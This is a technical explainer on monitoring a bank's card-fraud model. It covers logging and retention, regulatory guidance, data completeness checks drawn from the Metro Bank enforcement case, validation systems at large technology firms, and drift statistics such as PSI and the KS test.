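A full log records where and when people shop and how much they spend. Criminals who stole it could use it to imitate each cardholder. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the bank may keep data that identify a person only for as long as its purpose requires. Replacing names and card numbers with codes reduces the harm from a leak, but the records remain personal data as long as the bank can link the codes back to people.

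The label delay is a reasonable minimum retention period. If most disputes take six weeks, a record deleted after 30 days would be useless for measuring missed fraud. To keep records longer, the bank has to justify each purpose, and some purposes need less than the whole record. Seasonal comparisons need only totals. Retraining needs features and labels but not the reviewer's identity, which is personal data about an employee. The bank can keep the table that links codes to people in a separate system, so that engineers studying drift can't access it.

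### Amazon's Model Monitor as an example

Amazon launched SageMaker Model Monitor in 2019 for companies that run their models on its cloud. As Nigenda and colleagues describe it, the server saves each request and response to its own disk, and a separate program uploads them in batches to hourly folders with UTC timestamps. The analysis runs later on other machines, so it doesn't delay predictions. Amazon measured changes of under 1% in processor and memory use with logging switched on. Analysis normally runs once an hour, with a random delay of up to 20 minutes to spread the load, so the first check on a fault that begins at 10:01 may not start until 11:20.

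*Capture data from real-time endpoint*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes an example of a saved record. The record contains the inputs as a row of unnamed numbers, the model's output, an event identifier, the time of the prediction and a version number for the record format. The folder name identifies the model. To match the camera record, the bank would have to add the event time, missing-value markers, feature-code and threshold versions, action, verdict and everything about the label.

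Model Monitor also saves only the server's inputs and outputs. If the server receives a raw payment and calculates the features itself, the log contains the payment but not the features. Nigenda and colleagues report that many customers send data that are compressed or haven't yet gone through a transformation the model uses, and that almost half of customers add their own code to convert inputs or outputs for analysis. If that code recalculates features, it brings back the risks of doing so.

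To attach labels, a customer has to include an identifier in each request and later upload the label with the same identifier. SageMaker generates a random identifier by default, according to the documentation of Arthur, a monitoring company, but callers can supply their own. The bank should send its transaction identifier, since the staff who handle disputes won't have seen SageMaker's. Matching identifiers may not be enough. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's user forum, a customer found that the service reported no data even though predictions and labels shared identifiers. The suggested explanation was one misnamed heading in the label file.

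Some settings could leave payments out of a fraud log without anyone noticing. Amazon's Python toolkit saves 20% of requests unless the customer chooses a different sampling rate. At that rate, the example bank would lose the records of about 800 of its 1,000 missed frauds each day. AWS also warns that logging stops when the server's disk is nearly full, and advises customers to keep disk use below 75%. These gaps would probably fall on the busiest days, when the bank most needs the data, so it should compare the number of payments logged with the number scored. AWS's *Data capture* explains that staff can also switch logging on and off or change the sampling rate while the model is running, which is another reason to store the rate in each record.

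Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says that AWS plans no new features. The notice directs customers to open-source examples, one of which monitors a card-fraud model and uses identifiers to match labels that arrive late to their predictions. The underlying logging works without Model Monitor, so a bank that designed its own record can keep that record and replace only the analysis.

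There is little evidence that any particular design catches more failures. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live production. Most of the fields in the camera record are included because certain questions can't be answered without them, more than because of any measured benefit.

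### What laws and bank supervisors require

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The *provider*, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use, must do *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A bank that builds its own model can be both provider and deployer. The Act lets banks meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial law.

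However, these duties probably don't apply to the example bank's model. The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank started using its fraud scores to decide who gets a loan, it could no longer rely on that exception. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

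US bank supervisors rely on guidance about *model risk*, the potential for financial harm from decisions based on models. For 15 years the main text was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the old guidance gave no method for ranking models by risk, whereas the new guidance supports matching the amount of oversight to a model's complexity, importance and use.

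SR 26-2 describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. It also describes *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. A bank can do this analysis on its live decisions only if it has saved its scores and can match them to labels, though SR 26-2 doesn't list fields to log or set a retention period.

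The guidance isn't binding. Regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as the example bank's classifier, but excludes generative and agentic AI. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so a bank that logged only what the guidance defines as a model would have no record of the hand-written rules that block payments alongside the classifier.

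## Checking that the data reaching the model are complete and correct

With a complete log, a bank can see what its model received, but not whether the values were correct. Data checks compare what arrived with what should have arrived. They don't need labels, so they can find a fault within minutes instead of the six weeks it would take to show up in customers' disputes. The bank should check first that data arrived, then that all of them did, and then the values, because the percentage of blanks among the payments that arrived means little if half of the day's payments are missing.

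### Late data

The example bank's model scores about 700 payments a minute. If payments stopped altogether, shops would complain almost at once, but a failure in one of the databases that supply the model's features is much easier to overlook. Suppose updates to the feature "payments in the past hour" stop at 14:00. By 15:00 the feature is 0 for every card, so it no longer distinguishes a thief who tries a stolen card ten times in ten minutes from a customer making one ordinary purchase.

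A freshness check raises an alert when the newest record in a feed is older than the feed's normal gap plus an allowance. Five minutes might suit card updates during the day, while a nightly file could have until 4 a.m. The check should use the event time inside the newest record, because a faulty job can deliver yesterday's file again with today's date. It should also run separately from the job it watches, since a job that never starts can't report its own failure.

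However, a file that arrives on time with half of its records missing will pass this check.

### Counting records at both ends

To find missing records, the bank can count the same day's payments in two systems, which is called *reconciliation*. Every payment in the source system should have one of three fates:

payments at source = scored + rejected as faulty + left out on purpose

Suppose the system that answers merchants handled 1,000,000 payments yesterday, but the model scored only 970,000, even though nobody rejected or deliberately left out any. If the bank only compared yesterday's volume with last week's and allowed for a 5% difference, it would miss the gap. Reconciling the two systems' counts needs almost no allowance, because both cover the same payments. Splitting the counts by type might then show that the model scored all 800,000 shop payments but only 170,000 of the 200,000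 online ones. At the usual online fraud rate of 0.6%, the missing 30,000 would include 180 frauds that the model could not flag. Payments from offline terminals, such as those on planes, arrive late, so the bank should repeat the count a day or two later.

Matching totals can hide errors that cancel out. If a bug makes the model score 5,000 payments twice and skip another 5,000, both systems still count 1,000,000 payments. Comparing the lists of transaction identifiers would expose the bug. The equation also balances however many records the software rejects, so the number of rejections needs a separate limit.

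### Metro Bank's unmonitored accounts

In November 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Metro Bank £16.7 million for failing to monitor over 60 million transactions for signs of money laundering. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a monitoring system that went live on 6 June 2016 and applied screening rules and scenarios to customers' transactions. The notice doesn't mention machine learning, but a model that relied on the same data would have missed the same transactions.

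A separate data store sent customer, account and transaction records to the monitoring system, which accepted a transaction only if it already held the matching account. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record was timestamped one day after the processing day, but the extraction code looked for records timestamped one day before it. The code therefore sent the transactions without the account, and the monitoring system rejected them. It also rejected later transactions on that account until the account record was updated.

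By July 2019 the error had affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion. The bank couldn't simply load the missing transactions afterwards, because the system rejected any whose date had passed.

The rejected records went into folders the bank called "Bad Data", and it had no process for dealing with the transactions among them. In the second half of 2017, staff raised the problem with a senior member of the bank's Financial Crime Steering Group. On 18 January 2018, the group agreed to a review, but it then removed the review from the final minutes because the concern had "not yet been substantiated". That left no action to follow up, and the group didn't discuss the problem again until April 2019.

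Meanwhile, less senior staff did try to substantiate it. By April 2018 they had reported 1.6 million rejected transactions in March alone, or 10.8% of the total. They also pointed out that nobody compared the records in the source systems with those in the monitoring system, so a record that failed to extract "may fail silently", as was happening to the accounts. In May a risk board ranked Bad Data fifth among its top five risks, and by July it was fourth. The board then asked a junior member to find out from a senior colleague who should be managing it. In August the junior member was moving to another team, so the board agreed that the task would go with them and stopped tracking it. The FCA knows of no substantive action that followed.

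The staff had found a serious problem but not its main cause. In their report, they traced 62% of rejected customer records to Partnerships, which served clients of intermediaries such as pension providers. In March 2019 a consultancy also linked the rejected transactions mainly to Partnerships. But by the staff's own figures, only 0.48% of customers were missing from monitoring, compared with 10.8% of transactions, and this gap was hard to explain. Part of it came from the bank's internal bookkeeping entries, which were in the feed although they needed no monitoring. The FCA concludes that the timestamp error was probably the only material cause of the rejected customer transactions.

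Metro discovered the error on 17 April 2019 while testing an upgrade to its core banking records, and applied a fix on 21 July. It did not start a daily completeness check until 17 December 2020, four and a half years after launch. The data store began sending a count of its records with each batch, and staff received an email if the number sent differed from the number received plus the number rejected.

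As the notice describes it, this reconciliation would have balanced throughout, although the FCA calls it effective and says that having such a check from the start could have exposed the error sooner. The data store never sent the missing accounts, so they weren't in its count, and their transactions appeared on both sides of the equation, once as sent and once as rejected. Two other comparisons would have worked better.

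| Comparison | Result with the timestamp error present |
|---|---|
| Records sent against records received plus rejected | No difference |
| Accounts in the data store against accounts in the monitoring system | About 238,000 missing on 1 July 2019, of which 166,358 were due to the error |
| Rejected transactions per month | 1,352,665 in July 2019, then 438 in August after the fix |

Metro could have compared the account lists in its first week. Rejection counts would have been harder to interpret, because thousands of internal entries a day obscured the customer transactions until December 2020. The new daily check is still useful because it can detect a different fault, the loss of records between the two systems.

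Metro later ran its monitoring scenarios on the missed transactions. A coding error initially left more than 1,400 customers out of this review, so the bank didn't finish it until March 2022. The review led to 153 reports of suspicious activity. Metro could not tell the FCA who had been responsible for the completeness of the data before January 2020.

### Fields, types and units

Once the bank knows that all the records have arrived, it can check their form. Every record must match the *schema*, a written agreement on each field's name, type and unit, and on whether the field may be blank.

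Nigenda and colleagues give the example of an alert about the wrong number of columns. The number was wrong because a service earlier in the pipeline had stopped *one-hot encoding* a feature, which means turning a category into several columns of zeros and ones. They suggest that the quickest remedy may be to undo the service's latest release. They also say that changes of unit, such as from kilograms to grams, are common in industry.

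Suppose an online payment processor starts sending the example bank amounts in cents instead of euros, so the €420 camera arrives as 42,000. A type check would pass this value because it is still a positive number. If each record also includes its unit, the bank's software can detect the change and convert the amount. But if the processor changes the amounts without updating the unit, the record still matches the schema even though the amount is wrong by a factor of 100.

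Validity checks can also miss swapped fields. The camera record gives 2 for the local hour and 0 for payments in the past hour. If these values are swapped, the record describes a purchase at midnight on a card with two recent payments, which is still valid.

### Missing values, ranges and categories

The bank can then check the values in each field by measuring *completeness* (the share of records in which the field isn't blank), setting the lowest and highest plausible values, and listing the permitted categories.

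In the example of the terminals that stopped marking 200,000 shop payments as made in person, the completeness of that field would fall from 100% to 80%. The bank would easily notice this drop, but only if it measured completeness before its pipeline filled each blank with "online". After that step, the field would be 100% complete but wrong for a fifth of the payments. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025) describes checks at three points: on data for the whole organisation, at the model, and on the model's results before anyone uses them. The bank would see the blanks if it checked the raw data at the first point.

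Some fields should be blank for some records. Online payments have no terminal number, so about 80% of the bank's payments normally have one, and that share changes with customers' shopping habits. A better rule is that at least 99% of *shop* payments must have one. Deequ, Amazon's open-source library for testing data, supports such conditions, as a similar rule in *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) shows.

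Checks on averages are better at catching unit errors that inflate a few values than errors that shrink them. Suppose the bank's average payment is €50 and 1% of payments arrive in cents. The average almost doubles, to €99.50. If a bug instead divides 1% of amounts by 100, the average falls only to about €49.50, which could happen on any day. Yet 10,000 payments a day are recorded at a hundredth of their true value, and the €420 camera appears to cost €4.20. Setting a minimum amount wouldn't help much, since people buy things for €4.20. Calculating the average separately for each payment processor might help if the bug affects only one of them.

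It is hard to decide what counts as an error in categorical data. In a fictional example from Chen and colleagues, a travel company uses Deequ to generate tests from a sample of its bookings. The tests reject the location "GER" because it isn't in the sample, although the programs that use the data can handle it. They also accept a completed booking with no email address, which makes another program crash. For a card-fraud model, a sensible compromise is to alert when unknown categories exceed a certain share of payments. One new merchant code is probably a new kind of shop, but unknown codes in 5% of payments would suggest a fault.

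None of these checks can detect a wrong value that looks normal, such as the 0 that the bank's software fills in when a database times out.

### Frozen and scrambled values

A stuck feed may keep sending its last value, which is present, valid and within range. A monitor can catch this by raising an alert when a field repeats a value too many times in a row, but the right limit differs greatly between fields. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) present a system for responding to drift that includes a filter for corrupted data. They found that the filter wrongly treated some features as stuck when it used a single limit for all of them. One such feature had seasonal runs of zeros.

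Their filter instead gives each feature its own limit on how long its value can stay unchanged. It finds the feature's longest unchanged run during a clean starting period, then treats the feature as frozen only if a later run exceeds some multiple of that length. A feature that never changed during the starting period is exempt.

Suppose the example bank uses a multiple of three. The same payment amount has never come up more than five times in a row, so the limit is 15, and the filter would detect a stuck amount within about two seconds. An exchange rate that the bank updates every working day stays the same from Friday to Monday, or for about three million payments, so its limit is nine days. That avoids false alarms over long weekends, but a stuck rate would go undetected for more than a week. For fields that change this slowly, checking the timestamp of the last update detects the fault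 much sooner.

Sadeghian and colleagues also exempt fields with only a few categories, because long runs of one category can be normal. The bank would need another check for those fields, such as tracking the share of payments in each category. If every shop payment suddenly had the same entry method, the shares would change at once.

Another fault leaves the averages alone and destroys the order. Suppose a feature has the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 over five hours, and a bug scrambles them into 30, 10, 50, 20 and 40. The mean is still 30 and the variance is the same. To detect this, Sadeghian and colleagues measure the average size of the step from one value to the next:

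average step = (|x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

For the original values it is 10. For the scrambled ones it is (20 + 40 + 30 + 20) / 4 = 27.5.

The test only works if the values had a meaningful order. Consecutive payments at a bank usually come from unrelated cards, so their amounts are already in nearly random order, and scrambling them would hardly change the average step. The bank could apply the test to hourly totals or to the history of a single card. It would still need another check, such as confirming that the card identifiers match, to catch a bug that attaches each payment to the wrong card's history.

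Sadeghian and colleagues tested the filter on public airline data that they had corrupted in two ways. When they replaced features with random values from each feature's range, the filter caught 99.9% of the corrupted records and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. When they instead changed the units in some records and added blanks, keeping the number of blanks below the filter's limit, it caught only 0.5%, even though the corruption raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points. They designed the second test to evade the filter, so it doesn't measure how often real faults would go undetected, but it does prove that a fault can stay within every limit and still increase errors.

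### Live features and training features

Even if the incoming data are correct, training–serving skew can spoil the features that the bank calculates from them. To check for skew, the bank can run a random sample of each day's logged payments through the code that prepares training data, and count how many features differ from those the live system calculated. The count should be close to zero. If skew affects 1% of payments, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 20,000.

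The recalculation must use only data that existed when the model scored the payment, or it will produce false differences, as with the camera purchase.

Suppose the live code gives the model the buyer's local hour, while the training code used UTC. The camera purchase took place at 2 a.m. local time, which is 1 a.m. UTC. Both are valid hours, so the earlier checks pass, but the model treats the payment as if it were made an hour later than it was. In summer the gap grows to two hours, so the model's behaviour could change when the clocks go forward in March, even if nobody has changed the code.

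The monitoring service that Nigenda and colleagues describe compares live inputs with the training data as a whole. This can reveal a large mismatch, but it also picks up real changes in customers' habits. Recalculation avoids that problem because both versions of a feature describe the same payment. However, it can't catch a fault that occurs before either piece of code runs. If a terminal leaves a field blank, both will calculate the same wrong feature.

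### Setting limits from past data

Most of these checks need a limit, and a bank with dozens of features will want to calculate limits from past data. One common method uses the previous week, as Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, explain. For any daily figure, such as a field's completeness, the normal range is

average of the past 7 days ± z × standard deviation of those 7 days

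where z is the number of standard deviations that the team will tolerate. The range moves with the data, whereas a fixed one goes out of date.

But a weekly pattern can make the moving range far too wide. Suppose restaurants account for 8% of the bank's payments from Monday to Friday and 14% at weekends. A fixed range of 7% to 9%, chosen on a weekday, would cause a false alarm every Saturday and Sunday. The moving range, calculated with z = 3 from an average of 9.7% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points, runs from 1.6% to 17.8%. It would avoid these false alarms, but it would also miss a fault on a Wednesday that removed three-quarters of restaurant payments and reduced their share to about 2%.

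The bank could compare each Wednesday with earlier Wednesdays instead. If those vary by only 0.3 points, the range becomes 7.1% to 8.9%, and even a modest fault would stand out. However, collecting seven Wednesdays takes seven weeks. Yearly events such as Black Friday are harder to check, because the bank might have only one or two earlier examples, perhaps from before it introduced the feature.

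Conversely, the limits can be too narrow for fields whose completeness rarely changes. If a field was 100% complete on each of the past seven days, its standard deviation is zero, and one blank among a million payments would breach the limit. The bank therefore needs to set a minimum width for the limits, for example by ignoring any change in completeness smaller than 0.1 percentage points.

Limits set from past data are also reliable only if those data were sound. Metro's system had the timestamp error from its first day. Its staff counted rejection rates of 12% in January 2018 and 10.8% in March, so a rate of 11% would probably have fallen within a limit based on that history. Staff can detect a fault that has always been present only by comparing the data with an outside standard, such as the full list of accounts.

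A fault that grows slowly can also widen the limits. To prevent this, Sadeghian and colleagues update their averages using only data that pass the checks. But if customers permanently move online, the new data may keep failing the checks, and the limits then won't adjust until somebody resets them.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If a figure is normally distributed when the data are sound, it will still fall more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. With alerts set at that threshold, a bank that checks four figures for each of 50 features daily would get a false alarm about every other day. Checking six figures for each of 20,000 features would produce more than 300 a day.

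### Automated validation at Amazon, Google and Meta

Large technology companies met this problem first. In 2018 Schelter and colleagues at Amazon presented a system that tests whether large datasets satisfy conditions declared by engineers. This work led to Deequ. In 2019 Breck and colleagues at Google described a system that checks every record against a schema and measures how far each feature's distribution has moved. According to Chen and colleagues, Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation are now widely used in industry.

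Shankar and colleagues describe what happened when Meta put such checks into practice. Meta retrains many models every few hours or days, often before engineers have found and repaired a fault in the data. The usual test of a new model on held-out records doesn't reveal the fault, because those records contain it too. After the data are repaired, the model can get worse again because it was trained on the faulty version.

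Meta already had both kinds of check, but engineers had to write and adjust conditions for thousands of features, many of which they hadn't created. The company also encouraged them to set an alert for any feature whose completeness fell by more than 30%. Engineers got so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. Some improved it by adjusting the limits by hand, but this took months, and the best limit varied between datasets. Shankar and colleagues add that alerts based on the distance between distributions also produced too many false alarms, both in their own work and in that of Breck and colleagues.

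Their answer, *partition summarization*, stores a separate summary of each day's data instead of merging the past into one average. A new day can then be compared with many individual days. They built a method called GATE on this idea:

1. It groups features that tend to rise and fall together.
2. For each feature it calculates six figures, including completeness, the mean and the number of distinct values, and expresses each as a number of standard deviations from the past week's average.
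3. It averages these within each group, so that 500 related features can't raise 500 alarms.
4. It measures how far the new day is from the most similar healthy days in the past, and raises an alert if the distance is unusually large.

Under this scheme a Sunday should resemble earlier Sundays, even if it looks nothing like the Saturday before.

GATE and several simpler methods were tested on two Instagram datasets, each with about a month of data and at least 20,000 features. An alert counted as correct if the model's performance dropped that day. Each method was set to catch 90% of the days with drops, and the methods were compared on precision, the share of alerts that were correct. On average, the best method had 2.9 times the precision of an earlier published method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. GATE had the highest precision in all six comparisons, though a slower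 statistical test matched it in two of them.

These improvements are large, but they come from a small sample. In the first dataset, only about five to ten days (17% to 33%) counted as failures, depending on how severe a drop had to be. In the second, 44% to 59% of days did, a far higher share than in most of Meta's systems. The test also took place at the company that built the method, and only in summer, so it couldn't show how well GATE works around Christmas.

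There is some evidence that GATE also helps engineers find causes. In one case, a model with more than 10,000 features had been performing badly for several days, and nearly every feature was unusual in some way. The most abnormal group contained many features related to audio, which led the engineers to a bug in the sound.

A card-fraud model with 50 features probably doesn't need a method like GATE. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a simple check for drops in completeness may be preferable when there are only a few features. When they tested statistics one at a time, completeness gave the fewest false alarms relative to the faults it caught. GATE also needed at least a week of data before its alerts were useful. The example bank would do better to start with reconciliation and completeness checks.

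### Tests generated from the model's code

More recent work tries to save engineers from writing the tests. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) reports that two popular tools, Soda and Great Expectations, now use AI to suggest rules from plain-language requirements. It also finds that people still have to do much of the work of turning requirements into executable tests, and that methods based on language models aren't yet reliable enough.

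Chen and colleagues criticize most automatic tests for being based on the data alone. Their system, PrismaDV, gives a language model the code that will use the data, along with a statistical profile of the data. The language model looks for assumptions in the code and writes tests for them.

For example, the bank's software divides each payment by the card's average purchase. A new card has no earlier purchases, so on its first payment the average may be zero and the division fails. A test using a sample of established cards would miss this, but anyone reading the code could see it. Reading the code can also show which fields the model ignores, so that faults in those fields needn't trigger an urgent alert.

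Chen and colleagues report that PrismaDV beat strong alternatives by more than 20 points on F1, which combines precision and recall, in finding the right conditions for 63 pieces of code. It did better by more than 26 points in predicting which data errors would cause trouble for 60 programs. The team created both benchmarks, and neither measures how the system would perform on months of live data at a company.

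They also propose improving tests over time using what they call *failure precision*, the share of a test's failures in which the program that used the data failed too. A bank could calculate this for its own checks, however it wrote them. If a range check on payment amounts failed 40 times last year and the fraud model went wrong on only two of those occasions, the check's failure precision is 5%, and the range is probably too narrow. But a fraud model seldom crashes, so the bank would first have to find out whether the model's scores had suffered, which may mean waiting for labels.

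## Comparing current inputs and scores with a baseline

Payments can pass every data check and still look different from the ones a model learned from. To find such differences, the bank compares a *current window*, such as the past day, with a *baseline window*, an earlier period that it treats as normal. The comparison doesn't need labels, so the bank can make it the same day. But it measures only how much the payments or scores have changed, not what effect the change has. Even a tiny change may send reviewers more payments than they can check, while a large one may be harmless.

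### Features, scores and flagged payments

Comparing each feature with its baseline helps to locate a cause. If payments from one country double, the bank knows to investigate those payments. But in a model with 50 features, some will shift on any given day, and many of those barely affect the score. Looking at features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose 20% of payments are online and 10% go to merchants new to the card. The share of payments that are both could double from 4% to 8% without changing either figure, and those are probably among the bank's riskiest payments.

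The scores would probably shift in that case, because the model combines the features and gives more weight to the ones that help predict fraud. If the bank monitors scores, it also has only one distribution to compare instead of 50. However, changes can cancel out, for example if scores rise for online payments and fall for shop payments.

The share of payments flagged omits nearly all of this detail, but it determines how many customers have a payment held and how many cases the reviewers receive. It also changes when somebody edits the threshold, even though the scores stay the same.

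### Choosing the two windows

The training data are an obvious baseline, since comparing current payments with them shows how much payments have changed from those the model learned from. But a model usually scores the payments it trained on more confidently than new ones, so comparing those scores with live scores could show apparent drift on the first day. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) describes how to avoid this by splitting the baseline data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. A simpler option for a bank with a good log is to use the inputs and scores from the model's first few weeks in service, once labels have confirmed that it was working well.

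A baseline that moves forward every day adapts to lasting changes, but it can hide slow changes. If the number of flagged payments grew by 1% a day, each day would have about 25 more than the day before, which is within the random variation of about 50. The number would double in 70 days. The growth would stand out against a fixed baseline within ten days. The bank can keep both baselines.

The length of the current window matters too. The bank flags about 104 payments in an average hour. An attack that doubled that number for one hour would add only 4% to the day's total, but that hour's count would be ten standard deviations above the hourly average if cases are independent. Much shorter windows are too noisy to be useful, because the bank flags fewer than two payments a minute.

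Both windows should also cover the same mix of hours and days. Most shops are closed at 2 a.m., so a larger share of payments is made online than at noon. The bank should therefore compare 2 a.m. on a Tuesday with the same hour on several earlier Tuesdays. It also needs a holiday calendar, because a holiday's payments can differ from those on a normal weekday. Ascension Day falls on a Thursday, but its payments resembled a Sunday's in the data from Lucas and colleagues.

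Scores in the baseline and current windows should come from the same version of the model. When engineers install a new version, they can run it on the logged features from the baseline window to get comparable scores.

### The Population Stability Index

Banks often summarise a change with the *Population Stability Index* (PSI). To calculate it, an analyst sorts the values of a feature or score into bins and compares each bin's share of payments in the two windows:

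PSI = Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the share of baseline payments in bin i and cᵢ is the share of current payments. If the shares are identical, PSI is zero. Any change makes it positive, and a bin contributes most when its share changes by a lot both in percentage points and as a ratio.

When the bank's online share rose from 20% to 40%, the PSI of that feature was

(0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 / 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ 0.196

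The share rose to 40% in two of the earlier examples, once because customers moved online and once because terminals stopped filling in a field. PSI is 0.196 in both, so the bank can't tell from it whether to retrain the model or repair the pipeline.

A very rare category may appear in only one of the windows, which makes PSI infinite (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). Analysts usually merge such categories with others or add a small count to each.

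### Where the limits of 0.1 and 0.2 come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the PSI's name and customary limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, and credits the older formula to the statistician Harold Jeffreys in the 1940s. Lewis wanted lenders to check whether current applicants still resembled the people whose records they had used to build a scorecard. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may require rebuilding the scorecard.

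Two upper limits are now in use. Oracle's *Population stability index*, a documentation page for its financial software, keeps 0.25. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, which documents a statistics package, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, both use 0.2. Oracle would therefore classify a PSI of 0.22 as a "minor shift", while Minitab would classify it as a severe difference.

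Neither version is well justified. Potgieter and colleagues call the limits arbitrary because Lewis didn't connect them to any particular size of shift or allow for random variation. *Metric Hub* presents its version as a rule of thumb. Minitab advises users to consider adjusting the limits based on how well they correspond to the model's performance, which is better guidance than either version.

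Potgieter and colleagues simulated applying the 0.25 limit to samples of different sizes. With 50 borrowers in ten equal categories and no real change, PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of trials, so a lender following the limit would often rebuild a sound scorecard. With 200 borrowers, this almost never happened. They also simulated a moderate real shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. PSI then reached the limit in 55% of trials with 50 borrowers but only 0.03% with 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect the shift, but a larger sample should keep the estimate below 0.25 when the true PSI is only 0.1. The simulation can't show whether 0.25 is the right limit.

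The false alarms occur because random variation alone produces a PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1) / (number of records), if the baseline shares are exact. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 borrowers and 0.000009 for the bank's million daily payments. When nothing has changed, PSI therefore tends to fall as the sample grows, although Minitab warns that it tends to increase with sample size.

The same mathematics gives a limit that depends on sample size. If nothing has changed, the number of records multiplied by PSI follows a chi-square distribution, so some statisticians want to replace the rule of thumb with a formal test. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) also argues for checks with a statistical basis. With four bins and a million payments, a test at the 5% level would raise an alert at a PSI of about 0.000008, which is less than a ten-thousandth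 of the customary 0.1. The bank needs a limit between these two values, but neither custom nor statistics determines what it should be.

### When the reviewers' work doubles

Suppose the bank sorts its scores into four bins, and the highest contains the flagged payments. One day the flagged share doubles.

| Score bin | Baseline | Current | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90% | 89.75% | 0.000007 |
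| Second | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Third | 2.75% | 2.75% | 0 |
| Flagged | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.001733 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.00174 |

The reviewers can check 2,500 cases a day but now receive 5,000. Yet PSI is about 0.0017, almost 60 times smaller than the lower customary limit of 0.1. For PSI to reach that limit, the flagged share would have to rise to about 3.85%, or 38,500 cases a day, and the bank would need 385 reviewers.

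PSI is so low because the change affects only a quarter of one percent of payments. Using more bins at the top of the scale wouldn't help much. If the bank split the flagged bin into ten and each part doubled, their total contribution to PSI would be the same.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test) doesn't need bins. For every possible score s, it compares the share of payments scoring s or less in each window, and it uses the largest gap:

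D = max |F_baseline(s) − F_current(s)|

Here F is the share of payments at or below the score. A gap of 0.01 means that at some score the two shares differ by one percentage point. Random variation always produces some gap, and a test at the 5% level raises an alert when

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

where n and m are the numbers of payments in the two windows. If payments are independent and nothing has changed, this happens about 5% of the time. With 1,000 payments in each window, the limit is 0.061. With a million in each, it is 0.0019.

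The share of payments scoring at or above the threshold has doubled from 0.25% to 0.5%, which produces a gap of 0.0025 between the baseline and current cumulative distributions. The KS test detects this gap, but it would also detect many unimportant changes and miss some important ones.

| Change | PSI of scores | KS gap | Alert from KS test? | Flagged payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share doubles | 0.0017 | 0.0025 | Yes | 5,000 |
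| 5,000 payments move from the lowest bin to the second | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | Yes | 2,500 |
| Thieves behind 500 caught frauds learn to stay below €300 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | No | 2,000 |

In the second row, no payment crosses the threshold, so the bank treats every customer as before, but the KS gap is twice as large as in the first row. In the third row, the model misses 500 more frauds a day. The KS test can't detect this even with two million payments, although the number flagged falls by ten times its usual random variation.

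Cloudera's 2021 experiment gives some idea of how often such tests raise unnecessary alerts. The researchers took about 495,000 records describing patches of forest, trained a classifier to predict the type of tree cover, and swapped features at three points in the data. Every 35,000 records, a KS test compared the classifier's current scores with its baseline scores, and an alert led to retraining. The test raised an alert in all 13 comparisons, but accuracy had changed only three times.

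Cloudera Fast Forward Labs got fewer false alarms by watching only the share of scores near the decision threshold. A chi-square test, which compares counts in categories, raised ten alerts, four of them false, and missed no real changes. A looser limit based on the share's past variation raised only five alerts but missed three real changes. These counts are hard to compare because each method triggered different retraining and so faced a different number of real changes. The KS test may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. Its baseline scores came from several models, each trained on part of the data, and forests of only five trees can give slightly different scores even when the data haven't changed.

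### Quantities that need their own monitor

The bank can avoid this problem by first deciding how large a change matters. Potgieter and colleagues base their alternative to PSI on this idea. Their test checks whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerable amount, instead of whether it has moved at all. However, they recommend setting that amount as a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. With the multiple they use in their examples, 0.7, the bank's tolerance would be about 35 payments a day in each bin, which is smaller than the normal variation in flagged payments. The bank would do better to base its tolerance on how much change its staff and customers can bear.

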